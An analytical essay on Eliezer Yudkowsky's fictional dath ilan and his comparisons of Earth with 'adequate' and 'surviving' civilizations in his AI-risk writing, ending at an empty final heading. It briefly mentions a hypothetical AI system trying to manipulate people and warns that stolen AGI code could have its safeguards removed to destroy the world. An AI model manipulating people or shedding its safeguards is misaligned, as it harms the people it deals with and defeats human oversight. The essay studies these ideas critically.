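# Dath ilan and the "adequate civilization" as a standard of comparison in Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk

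## Dath ilan and the idea of an adequate civilization

Dath ilan is a fictional parallel Earth invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. Its people reason and cooperate far better than real people do. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do at least the full range of intellectual work that humans do. MIRI's central subject is alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky expects an unaligned AGI to kill everyone, and he thinks humanity is preparing badly for AGI.

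When Yudkowsky says that humanity is handling a problem badly, he is often comparing it with another civilization that would have handled the same problem well. In his fiction, that civilization is called dath ilan and has its own government. In his essays on AI, including "AGI Ruin" and "Death With Dignity" (both 2022), it is usually an unnamed planet that does better than ours. His earlier book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) provides the theory behind the comparison, using ideas from economics to explain how a society full of capable people can leave an easy and important job undone.

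### A world where Yudkowsky is average

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan on April 1, 2014, in a Tumblr post titled "My April Fools' Day Confession". He joked that he was an ordinary man from another world who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, and that the ideas Earth credited to him were commonplace at home. On April 1, 2021, he held an "ask me anything" (AMA) session on Facebook about life there. Ben Pace collected the answers as "I'm from a parallel Earth with much higher coordination: AMA" on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. Most of the detail about dath ilan comes from later glowfic, collaborative stories in which writers take turns posting for their own characters. In the longest of these, a young dath ilani named Keltham lands in a much worse world and has to explain his own.

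These sources describe slightly different places. According to *Dath Ilan*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky later revised the 2014 version heavily, on the premise that he is the median person in dath ilan. Another wiki entry, *Medianworld*, describes the general method of shifting the whole distribution of human personalities until it centers on one person, then working out what customs, governments and technology would follow. An average man from the revised dath ilan, brought to Earth as a child, would read about the standard theories of rational choice and come up with Yudkowsky's alternative on his own.

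*Dath Ilan*, an older version of the same entry by Yudkowsky and Ravid, puts the average IQ there at 143 in Earth terms. On the usual scale (mean 100, standard deviation 15), about one person in 500 on Earth scores that high. Dath ilan reached this average through an unknown number of generations of "heritage optimization", selection that the government encouraged with subsidies. Its population is only a billion. All children learn to reason as part of ordinary schooling. A single world government, Governance, sits above cities with varying local rules. A separate order, the Keepers, trains in reasoning much more rigorously, handles dangerous knowledge and acts as a counterweight to Governance. Dath ilan's equivalent of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, took her idea for nuclear weapons to the Keepers before she told Governance.

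The simplest example of what all this makes possible is a traffic system. A speech for Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering popular with LessWrong readers, retells the example. Electric cars were slow to spread on Earth partly because a battery good for 200 miles is expensive. A shared fleet of self-driving cars would remove the problem, since only the rare long trip would need a long-range car. Self-driving is hard on open streets and much easier in closed tunnels. But tunnels full of gasoline cars fill with fumes, so they need electric cars, and each part of the system ends up depending on the others. In dath ilan, where everyone learns at age nine how groups get stuck like this, people built all the parts together, first in a test city and then everywhere.

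### What dath ilan does about AGI

The narrator of the 2014 post infers the policy from the fact that nobody at home discussed engineered viruses, nanotechnology or advanced machine intelligence, although the "serious people" who led the place must have thought of them. Computing had stalled about ten years before he left, and in hindsight he is fairly sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips if its leaders had wanted them. Yet the public heard a surprising amount about the mathematics of agents that can modify themselves. He guesses that the leaders wanted as many people as possible to check the theory their AI developers were relying on, without telling anyone what it was for. In the 2021 answers, Yudkowsky again assumed that the leaders were really worried about AGI, although officially they talked about hypothetical aliens and economic breakdown.

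One of the stories describes a secret meeting a few generations before the time of Thellim, a dath ilani character. The highest of the Keepers met with the nine Legislators at the top of the government, and together they summoned the 324 Representatives to an emergency closed assembly. The Keeper told them that the universe had turned out to be more dangerous than anyone had hoped, and that civilization had to turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving. It would have to slow or halt several major technologies, and enforce this with electronic surveillance far more pervasive than anyone had previously considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, should appear to burn out or retire, and then work on a hidden project under maximum security. She did not give the Representatives her reasons, because dath ilan had not yet built the means to stop the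 information from spreading, and explaining would have added a noticeable risk.

AGI does not appear by name in that speech. The connection to AGI comes from Yudkowsky's other remarks, including his confirmation that a 97 percent forecast in one of the stories reflects dath ilan's chances of solving alignment.

Dath ilan has also hidden its history from its own public, putting away the old books and mothballing the old cities. The *Dath Ilan* entry explains this as a storytelling choice, since a character who has never read about a badly coordinated society must discover Earth, or somewhere worse, from scratch. Within the fiction, Keltham suspects there is more to it. He notices that he knows no standard speculations about superhuman agents, though plenty of people should have come up with some. He also recalls the Keepers betting, in markets that forecast the results of policies, against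 a bigger push to teach ordinary children computer science. The only reason given to the public was that people would later vote it a bad idea. He recognizes that the Keepers, if corrupt, could steer civilization by these same means. So dath ilan's defense against AGI depends on a public that reasons well but agrees to obey restrictions it cannot examine.

### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

Some readers of the 2021 thread complained that questions about how dath ilan had solved a problem kept getting the same answer, that its people are good at coordination. *Inadequate Equilibria* explains much more about mechanisms, though mostly those that make societies fail. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* quotes the book's preface, which describes a generalized notion of efficient markets for guessing where a society will be effective at some widely shared goal. The phrase "adequate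 civilization" appears in the publisher's description, MIRI's *Inadequate Equilibria*. The book depends on distinguishing three ideas.

A price is *efficient*, relative to you, if you cannot predict its average change, though it may still move a lot. Suppose a stock has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15 and a 50 percent chance of staying put. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so knowing these odds earns you nothing. Yudkowsky thinks that setting the short-term relative prices of large American stocks is what modern civilization does best, because thousands of well-paid people compete to find errors, and whoever finds one gets rich by correcting it.

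*Inexploitability* is weaker, because an inexploitable market can contain plain mistakes as long as nobody can profit from them. Yudkowsky's example is a boom town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 fools who think that prices only go up, and 10,000 investors who expect a crash. If the houses were stocks, the investors could borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later for less, which would push the price down. Nobody can do that with a house, so the fools bid against one another until half of them drop out, and the price stays too high. Anyone can buy an underpriced house, however, so bargains disappear at once. Such a market has many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones, and an outsider can correctly call its prices silly without being able to profit from them.

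*Adequacy* concerns results that people care about. Yudkowsky calls a part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, for example, if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives at that price. Adequacy is always relative to a task and a cost, so a society can be superb at pricing shares and poor at medicine. Civilizational inadequacy, a term that recurs in arguments about AI, is the claim that a whole society predictably fails at important tasks that are within its abilities.

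Yudkowsky applied the idea to his wife Brienne's seasonal depression, which the standard light box did not relieve. He searched online for a couple of hours and found no study of much brighter light. The lack of studies would suggest that brighter light does not work only if medicine were adequate at finding cheap treatments, and he doubted that it was. He strung about 130 LED bulbs around the apartment, and she improved. One person's improvement is weak evidence for the treatment, but the experiment was cheap enough to be worth trying whether or not it worked.

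### Why nobody fixes it

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy under three headings, and admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

Sometimes the people with the power to decide gain nothing from deciding well. Yudkowsky argues that the Bank of Japan created too little money for years, which cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. Investors knew this and had already marked down Japanese shares, so no one could profit from knowing it, and trading shares could not change the policy. Only the bank's governors could change it, and they earned no bonus if the economy grew.

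Sometimes a person knows the answer but cannot prove it to those who need it. The used-car market illustrates the problem. The seller of a sound car worth $10,000 says it is sound, but so does the seller of a bad one. The buyer cannot tell the two cars apart and offers $8,000. Owners of sound cars then withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers grow warier. Yudkowsky thinks public warnings work the same way, because so many people demand urgent attention that listeners cannot tell an honest alarm from the rest.

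He gives most weight to bad equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Suppose a new site for classified ads is better than Craigslist. Buyers and sellers stay on Craigslist because the other group is there. They would all gain from moving together, but anyone who moved alone would find nobody to trade with.

Research funding can fail in a similar way. Suppose academics will take up any project that promises at least two citations per day of work, and funders will pay for any project that brings enough prestige per dollar. Suppose also that one project would produce 100 years of healthy life per dollar but few citations and little prestige. A selfless researcher could not get it funded, and a selfless funder could not find a qualified researcher to do it. One altruist in the right place can often fix a system with a single fault,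 but here the incentives of both researchers and funders are at fault.

In all of these cases the individuals may be intelligent and decent. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson admired the book but doubted this part of it. He wrote that in about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracy, a single person could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. Dath ilan has both cleverer people and better institutions, so the disagreement affects how to explain its success. If Aaronson is right, much of the benefit would come from the people, whereas the account in *Inadequate Equilibria* implies that cleverer people inside the same institutions could stay just as stuck.

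### The visitor and the dying infants

The chapter "Moloch's Toolbox" applies these causes to one case. Some babies are born with too little working bowel and must be fed through a vein. The American formula copied the proportions of fat, protein and carbohydrate in breast milk, but from 1961 its fat came from soybean oil, which is rich in omega-6 fats and poor in the omega-3 fats the brain needs. Yudkowsky cites a popular health book by Jaminet and Jaminet for the results. About 30 percent of the infants on soybean oil died by the age of four. In a trial with babies whose livers were already damaged, 18 of 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. In 2012 one hospital in the United States could supply the better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. By 2016 doctors could apply for an emergency permit, but usually only after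 the damage had begun.

Three characters discuss this: the Visitor, who comes from a better-run world; Simplicio, who blames cowards, sheep and conspiracies; and Cecie, a "conventional cynical economist" who speaks for the theory.

The Visitor first asks why there are no riots. Cecie answers that hardly anyone knows. Perhaps a tenth of the public already believes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is killing people, and perhaps one in a thousand of those knows the relevant chemistry of fats. That leaves one person in 10,000, whose alarm sounds like everybody else's. The Visitor then asks why nobody has run a study big enough to settle the matter. In the Visitor's world, two independent teams volunteer to check any important finding and share the credit with the discoverer. On Earth, the discoverer gets the credit, leading journals reject replications, and universities hire based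 on publications in those journals. An editor who was alone in changing the rules would lose good papers to rival journals.

A doctor who gives a baby an unapproved formula loses their job, and a hospital that keeps such a doctor faces a lawsuit. Hospitals don't publish death rates because the first to do so would frighten its patients with a number they couldn't compare to anything. Voters don't demand reform because they vote for candidates who look electable, and journalists treat talk of reforming the system as a blunder. The Visitor complains that every time someone appears to be acting insanely, Cecie explains it as a sane response to someone else's insanity. This is the theory in brief, and the Visitor draws it out by asking questions long after a person from Earth would have stopped.

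The dialogue never names the Visitor's planet. It resembles dath ilan in having prediction markets for policy and trusted leaders called "Serious People", much like the "serious people" of the 2014 post, but the Visitor's views on openness don't fit dath ilan. The Visitor holds that science is by definition the knowledge that everyone can check, and is appalled that journals charge for access, whereas dath ilan hides its whole past. Both worlds serve as standards of good conduct, but following one or the other would mean rather different advice for Earth about openness.

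Medical evidence and practice have changed slowly since 2017. *SO,MCT,OO,FO-ILE Is Associated With Better Side Effect Profile* (2023), an observational study of critically ill children, found that a blend of soybean, medium-chain, olive and fish oils had a better side effect profile than soybean oil alone. Yet Contemporary Pediatrics' *Empiric selection of lipid emulsion in hospitalized neonates* describes pure soybean oil as still the most common standard in the United States, though alternatives are becoming more common. It also calls the origin of the liver disease "highly complex", which is a reason to be cautious about the dialogue's treatment of the oil as simply poison.

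Yudkowsky concludes from the case that if part of a society is inadequate at saving lives at some price, the whole society is too, because anyone looking for the best available way to do good could have stepped in. Since nobody did, everyone able to understand the problem, willing to act on it and capable of starting a project must have had something more urgent to do, and there must be very few such people. He counts AI among the more urgent things. Before 2015, he writes, great effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment, and in 2017 worried researchers still told him that they did not dare voice their worries aloud.

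### Telling a real failure from overconfidence

At the end of the dialogue, a bystander objects that the planet cannot be that dysfunctional, so perhaps the premise is wrong and soybean oil is fine. Yudkowsky calls this style of thought "modest epistemology", the habit of treating disagreement with an institution as evidence against oneself. He spends much of the book arguing against it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought the attack on modesty failed. His *Book Review* (2017) on Slate Star Codex praised the analysis of failing institutions but called the treatment of modesty the book's biggest disappointment. His defense of modesty starts with his father, who used to leave sales presentations for time-share apartments convinced that he should buy one. Each time, the family reminded him that buyers always regret it. He still found the pitch persuasive, but he considered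 himself a typical member of the audience, so he didn't buy. Yudkowsky had asked to see modest people achieving great things. Alexander replied that modesty is meant to prevent disasters, and that people don't become famous for avoiding a bad purchase.

Alexander also saw a regress. You may overrule a great institution if it is the kind that fails, but you may also be wrong about which kind it is. Yudkowsky's answer is partly that people who read such a book are probably better reasoners than average. Alexander granted that this was likely true but found it unsatisfying, like a guide that tells everyone to buy lots of stocks but is mailed only to Warren Buffett. Bayesian Investor, in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), was also unconvinced that modesty does harm in general, and suspected that it does so mainly in tasks unlike anything humans evolved to do, such as planning a startup.

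Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, the book's fourth chapter, he concedes that some readers will find a broken incentive behind every problem and conclude that they can beat the system, and that no rule of reasoning can stop a really determined person from making this mistake. He recommends building an explicit theory of where systems work and where they fail, and seeing how it applies in different parts of the world. Elsewhere he advises spending most of one's time on the question itself and less on who is reliable, and judging one's own brain as strictly as other people's. He lists some of his own wrong predictions, including a lost bet that AI would improve more slowly than it did.

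This does not end the regress, but neither does deference, since choosing whom to defer to is also a judgment. The method does add claims that other people can check, about who has the power to decide, what they stand to gain, and who else could step in. It does not always support the dissenter. In the time-share case, it leads to the same advice the family gave, because a salesman will promise that there are no hidden problems whether or not there are any.

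Its weakness is that bad incentives show only that an institution could be failing, so it takes separate evidence to establish that it is. For the infants, there was a small trial. The Bank of Japan changed its policy in 2013, and Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3 percent, but many other things could have affected that single figure. For AGI, there is no second Earth that tried a different policy, so the better-run civilization has to be imagined.

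## Surviving worlds and dignity: the argument in the AI essays

Neither of Yudkowsky's best-known essays on AI names dath ilan. He published "Death With Dignity" on April 1, 2022, eight years to the day after the post that introduced dath ilan. In it he wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that humanity was not going to, and that people should now try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He regretted that Earth could not be one of the "more dignified planets", which would have identified the real difficulties and put thousands of brilliant young people to work on them instead of on theoretical physics. He later describes "surviving worlds", possible futures of our own Earth in which people keep facing a bad situation honestly until some part of it turns out easier than they expected, and are ready to take advantage of it.

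*AGI Ruin* followed in June 2022, as a list of 43 numbered points. It does not mention dath ilan either. The closest it comes is a remark in item 2 that "Earthlings" have no word for useful cognitive power, which sounds like a complaint from a visitor. The comparison comes in items 41 to 43, after 36 items on why AGI is deadly and alignment hard. Yudkowsky opens the final part with an imaginary reader who grants the difficulties but supposes that the field of AI safety is making progress on them, and the last items are part of his answer.

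In item 41, Yudkowsky says his own situation is "not what surviving worlds look like." Twenty-one years into the work, and after trying hard to find a replacement before his health got worse, he was still the only person who had written such a list unprompted. He concedes that someone else may have had the knowledge but not the ability to write it up, though he doubts it.

In item 42 he writes that by this point surviving worlds have a written plan that is "not secret", and that they had one several decades earlier. On Earth, he says, every candidate plan has gaping holes that he can point out instantly, and most organizations have no plan because he has not taken the time to yell at them.

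In item 43, Yudkowsky adds that the key people in surviving worlds look for flaws in their own plans, instead of proposing solutions and leaving others to prove them wrong. People there also started earlier, and half of those going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. When someone raises a problem that might one day kill the planet, others respond with either a plan for solving it or a reason it shouldn't arise. He complains that people on Earth shrug and ask how anyone could be sure.

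MIRI hosts a revised version, last updated in May 2025, which drops items 41 and 42 and keeps most of item 43. The sentence about leaving everything to "one tired guy with health problems" is gone, as are the references to Earthlings. The cuts remove Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written the list, which was the part of the comparison that outsiders could least easily check. In a new passage, he uses a standard that exists on Earth, complaining that people who aim to build AGI put less diligence into foreseeing technical failures than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge.

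### What follows from a missing plan

The argument of these items has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A world that is going to survive AGI would by now show certain features, such as a plan, an early start, many gifted people at work and leaders who hunt for their own mistakes.
2. Our world does not show them.
3. So ours is probably not a world that is going to survive.

Yudkowsky treats the features as close to necessary for survival but far from sufficient. "A lot of those better worlds will die anyways," he writes, because alignment is hard to get right on the first try.

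The argument depends most on how common the features are among surviving worlds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 worlds face AGI and 200 survive, so a world picked at random has a 20 percent chance. If 30 percent of the dying worlds have the features, then 240 worlds plan carefully and still die, and 560 die without the features. If 90 percent of the surviving worlds have the features, only 20 survivors lack them, and a world without them has a 20 in 580 chance of surviving, or about 3 percent. But if only half of the surviving worlds have the features, 100 survivors lack them. The chance is then 100 in 660, or about 15 percent, so the missing plan is only mildly bad news.

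These numbers are consistent with Yudkowsky's proviso, since more than half of the worlds with the features die in the first case (240 of 420). Strengthening the proviso changes the result less than changing the first premise does. If 60 percent of dying worlds and 90 percent of surviving ones had the features, a world without them would still have only about a 6 percent chance of surviving.

The plan, the recruits and the early start should also count as roughly one piece of evidence, because a society that had worried about AGI for decades would probably have all three, and one that hadn't would have none. Someone who treated them as three independent signs, each as strong as in the first case, would lower the chance from 20 percent to less than 0.1 percent despite having learned hardly anything new.

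Yudkowsky supports the 90 percent figure with the earlier items. In most fields, he writes, beginners start out optimistic, fail, and become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. With AGI, he argues, the first serious failure kills everybody, so there are no veterans and the work has to succeed on what he calls the first critical try. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If he is right about the first try, careless worlds will rarely survive. But if alignment is easier than he thinks, or if lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, many of the surviving worlds will have been careless. The surviving-worlds argument therefore depends on his technical case and gives little independent reason to accept it.

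The disagreement is older than either essay. In an online discussion in November 2021, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, told Yudkowsky that he kept seeing ways to survive that involved luck and did not "say good things about our civilization", but that were not improbable enough to call miracles. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to rocket engineering. The forces in a rocket are large compared with the strength of its materials, so an engineer who misunderstands the design gets an explosion, not a smoother flight than expected. Nate Soares of MIRI suggested an optimist might respond that many things do work out easily, and people don't notice them because they get resolved quickly.

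"Death With Dignity" shows what surviving worlds without the features would look like. They branch off from the Earth of 2022, which by Yudkowsky's account had no plan, and survive through unexpected good luck. He thinks such worlds are extremely rare, but they are the only surviving worlds his readers can still hope to be in, because no one can go back several decades and give Earth a plan.

### Dignity in bits

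In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky already used "dignity" loosely. He offered Shah a choice between a story in which humanity dies with "an unrealistic amount of dignity" and a realistic one in which everyone dies much faster. In the dignified story, researchers argue over whether to let their system trade stocks, and there is an enormous fuss when the system starts trying to manipulate people.

The following April he gave the word a definition: the units of dignity measure gains in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the logarithm in base 2 expresses them in bits:

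log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each doubling of the odds of survival adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent changes the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, a gain of about one bit. Raising it from 50 to 80 percent changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, which is two doublings, or two bits.

Yudkowsky chose this scale because he pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, the "logistic success curve". Near the bottom, the curve is so flat that improvements barely change the chance, and he jokes about doubling it from 0 percent to 0 percent. On a log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, so the same improvement counts equally whatever the starting odds. Ten bits would raise humanity's chance from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. He accepts that enough dignity would therefore mean survival, but advises readers not to get their hopes up, because he expects further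 bad news to outweigh the few projects that help.

The scale makes no difference to somebody choosing between two actions at one moment, since the action that raises the chance of survival more also raises the log odds more. It does matter when comparing help given in different circumstances. Going from 50 to 80 percent earns only twice as much dignity as going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, yet it adds 300 times as much chance of survival. Yudkowsky meant the reframing to work especially on an emotional level, and it is better suited to that than to comparing stakes. A person who would be discouraged by only going from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can think of it as gaining a whole bit.

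The definition also rules out some acts that might look heroic. Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a doubtful scheme will work just because everyone will die otherwise. People who do this tend to make one convenient assumption after another without keeping count. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true (again an invented figure), it has less than a 1 percent chance of working.

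### Adequate, surviving and fictional worlds

Adequacy describes how well a society performs a task, so an adequate civilization isn't necessarily a surviving world. It can still die if nobody could have solved alignment on the first try, and an inadequate civilization can survive by luck. A more dignified planet has better odds of survival than ours, whether or not it survives.

Dath ilan is a single invented society with many other peculiarities, and even its survival is not certain. Yudkowsky linked its chances of survival to a 97 percent forecast, which comes from markets on whether its frozen dead will live again. *how dath ilan coordinates around solving ai alignment*, a collection of passages on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the scene with these markets. In log odds, 97 percent is about five bits above an even chance and about fifteen bits above a 0.1 percent chance.

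Dath ilan, surviving worlds and adequate civilizations are easy to confuse, but they are separate ideas. Dath ilan spent generations selecting for intelligence, but it does not follow that surviving worlds usually do so, or that a civilization has to do so to be adequate. Nor is everything Yudkowsky writes about surviving worlds true of dath ilan, and what he writes about their secrecy plainly isn't.

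### The plan that is not secret

The surviving worlds of item 42 have a public plan, while dath ilan keeps its project secret. An ordinary dath ilani who judged their own world by item 42 would see no plan, no field of research and no public concern, and would wrongly conclude that it was doomed.

The narrator of the 2014 Tumblr post suspects that dath ilan was silent about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable, because its leaders had decided that it "would not get better if everyone was talking about it". Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view of Earth in "Death With Dignity". He thinks that in the most likely surviving worlds, people survived partly because they talked about the risk, even though this might cause panic. He also rejects lying to keep the public calm, arguing that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they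 will be unable to coordinate when hope appears. The staged retirements in dath ilan are hard to reconcile with that advice.

Yudkowsky's own experience explains some of the difference. He writes that he tried for a while to live by the rule of not panicking people, and that it did not particularly work. Another reason is that dath ilan's leaders can hold back computing across their whole world, while on Earth, as he observes in item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. A secret plan here could not stop the other developers or attract half of the string theorists.

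*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) makes a finer distinction between openness and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need, and MIRI published it in May 2022. It uses "adequate" more narrowly than the book does, to describe a project good enough to get through one particular danger. The six requirements are trustworthy command, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how alignment can fail, sufficient resources, and two kinds of secrecy. "Closure" keeps ideas and code inside the project, and "opsec", or operational security, protects them from theft. At the lowest level of opsec, random people cannot wander through the building. At the adequate level, major governments cannot quietly steal the code without an unusual effort.

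The reason for all this is that Yudkowsky expects the project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet safely use to stop others from destroying the world. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

Such a project could still announce its existence. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that he would mostly want to advertise a good project loudly, so that people could put their resources into it. He also doubted that an adequate project could exist in 2022 without his knowing. To the extent that one trusts his view of the field, this partly answers the worry that Earth, like dath ilan, might have a plan its citizens can't see. He and Yudkowsky describe a publicly known project that keeps its technical knowledge secret, whereas dath ilan conceals the project itself and publicizes much of the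 basic theory.

MIRI's 2025 revision keeps the claim that surviving worlds have plans but omits item 42, so it no longer states that the plans are public.

### Distant cousins and ordinary bridges

Yudkowsky comes closest to describing dath ilan in these essays when he discusses resources. On his scale, an adequate project has a two-year lead over everyone else. Two levels higher, the project he labels "unrealistic" is a single worldwide Manhattan Project with far more computing power and talent than any rival, free to spend at least ten extra years on alignment. He writes that this is how "our distant, surviving cousins are doing it" in parallel histories that split from ours centuries ago and became more competent.

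He then tells readers not to try it. On Earth, people who could not be trusted with the project would probably control it, and it would add one more dangerous competitor. As with dath ilan's tunnels and electric cars, copying one part of a better system can make things worse when the other parts are missing. So a surviving world can show how far behind Earth is, but not what Earth should do next.

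In an article that TIME published on March 29, 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite global halt to large AI training runs. He repeats his complaint that "there is no plan" and adds a comparison with bridge engineering. If society held AGI research even to the lesser standards that apply to a bridge for a couple of thousand cars, he writes, the whole field would shut down tomorrow. Readers can assess this comparison by finding out how engineers check bridges, without needing an opinion about which possible worlds survive. But it proves less than a comparison with surviving worlds, because engineers learned their standards partly from bridges that fell down, and Yudkowsky argues that nobody will get to learn that way with AGI. Meeting bridge standards might therefore not be enough, though falling short of them is a reason for alarm.

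MIRI's central forecast in *The Problem* is human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or techniques. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a similar conditional claim. Because it covers anyone who builds the technology, it does not depend on how Earth compares with a better planet.

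Posts on X in which Yudkowsky names dath ilan to make an argument about AI are hard to find. His remarks about AGI in the 2021 Facebook session described dath ilan and did not criticize Earth's AI policy. The 2014 Tumblr post comes closer to such an argument. Its narrator guesses that if his arrival on Earth had any purpose, it was to handle the coming intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He is dismayed by how slowly Earth came to support that work.

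## Can an invented civilization be evidence about the real one?

In 2007, more than six years before he introduced dath ilan, Yudkowsky published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay against using stories as evidence. He was tired of hearing about the *Terminator* films when he brought up advanced AI. LessWrong's wiki entry *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the error as drawing conclusions about the real world from "statements invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

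People who make this mistake don't believe the film is true, but Yudkowsky thinks they treat it as something that happened on another planet. They ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if they were asking about events at Alpha Centauri. He once caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much more capable. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was making excuses for a fictional person.

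Even a careful author's story makes a bad forecast, because a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and a storyteller has to pick one. Yudkowsky parodies a story told in probabilities, with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. An author makes hundreds of such choices when inventing a setting, but once the setting has a short name, it starts to feel like a single idea. The name "dath ilan" covers a world government, subsidized selection for intelligence, a hidden past and a secret AI project. The author also chooses which questions the story raises. Someone who begins with *The Matrix* asks who would win a war between humans and machines, and may never ask how many different kinds of mind an AI could have.

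### Data, illustration or proposal

Anyone who argues that a secret alignment project would work on Earth because it is working in dath ilan commits the error Yudkowsky called generalization from fictional evidence, since the project works there only because he wrote that it does.

A fictional society can also illustrate a standard that has other support. One way to check for that support is to remove the fiction and see what is left. *Inadequate Equilibria* would be duller without the Visitor, but its claims about why journals reject replications would depend on the same facts about journals. If the surviving worlds were cut from *AGI Ruin*, it would still contain the observation that Earth has no good plan and the technical argument that Earth needs one.

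The phrase "surviving worlds" is more likely to mislead than the Visitor, because it sounds as if someone has observed such worlds. The 2007 essay warns about a related mistake, arguing from imaginary evidence, as when someone predicts gold at the rainbow's end and then counts the predicted gold as proof. Yudkowsky can use surviving worlds to express what his technical views imply, but the plans in those worlds can't confirm his views, because he based the plans on those views.

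Fiction can also contain proposals, such as a new kind of market or a different way of teaching children. A proposal needs its own argument, even if it comes from a story. A reader of the 2022 forum post "How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment" pointed out that learning an idea worked in the fiction adds almost nothing to the idea itself, especially when the author gives little detail about why it worked.

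### The 97 percent figure

That post started the longest argument over whether anything in dath ilan is evidence. It quotes a scene in which Keltham says that about a hundred dath ilani a year "die for real". The rest go into cold storage until civilization can revive them. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities, put the chance of revival at 97 percent. Keltham explains that this figure already allows for everything that could go wrong with the technology, the storage or civilization itself. He finds such confidence about the distant future ridiculous. The Keepers may trade in these markets, and he infers that they think they could make thirty claims like this and be wrong once.

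The post's author read the number as a 97 percent chance that dath ilan solves alignment, and reported that Yudkowsky had agreed when asked. On this reading, reviving people requires an aligned AGI, so the chance of getting one must be at least as high as the chance of revival.

Several commenters replied that dath ilan might revive people without AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dath ilan builds an aligned AGI in half of its possible futures, and revival succeeds in 99 percent of those. In the other half it never builds an AGI, and slower research succeeds 95 percent of the time. The overall chance of revival is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.97, although the chance of solving alignment is 50 percent. One commenter thought a 97 percent chance of revival was compatible with a chance of solving alignment below 1 percent.

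The scene implies that dath ilan has at least a 97 percent chance of lasting until the revival, whatever technology it uses, because a civilization that AGI has destroyed can't revive anybody. That fits a world that refuses to build AGI at least as well as one that has learned to align it. The scene alone doesn't support the stronger reading, which depends on Yudkowsky's reported confirmation.

Another objection was that most traders don't know AGI is a danger, so their bets can't reflect it. A commenter wrote that if the Keepers have enough money to set the price, the result is "a press statement from the keepers" and no longer a market. The post's author suggested that ordinary people might decline to bet against better-informed Keepers, but then a careful observer could learn something about the Keepers' secrets from the prices. Another commenter answered that the Keepers' reputation is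 partly meant for this, because it lets them warn people off a project by betting against it, and people will believe them without asking why.

Some readers thought 97 percent was too high for any civilization, since if a thousand independent dangers threatened the frozen people, each could have only about a 0.003 percent chance of ruining everything. A defender answered that known natural dangers are much too small to account for the remaining 3 percent, citing estimates of about 1 in 100,000 per millennium for asteroids and comets. He asked the doubters what chance they would give the most competent human civilization they could imagine, starting with 1980s technology. One reply was that any estimate outside 40 to 60 percent is hubris for technology nobody yet understands. That range seems too narrow for a technology that breaks no known physical law and has centuries to arrive, but it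 doesn't follow that 97 percent is right.

The simplest objection was that the number is made up. The post's original title announced dath ilan's 97 percent chance as if it were a finding, and one reader compared the title to a headline reporting that J. K. Rowling puts the GDP of wizarding Britain at a million Galleons.

The best defense of the number is in the 2007 essay, where Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge's decision to depict Tunç as weak was some evidence of what Vinge expected, though Vinge might have had other reasons for it. If Yudkowsky did confirm the reading, the number would be better evidence of his own expectations than Tunç was of Vinge's. It would mean he thinks a competent enough human civilization would very probably solve alignment. He also thinks Earth very probably won't, so he must attribute most of the difference to the civilizations and not to the problem. That helps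 readers understand him, but both estimates depend on his picture of the problem, so the gap between them shouldn't persuade a reader who doubts that picture.

### Starting with cleverer people

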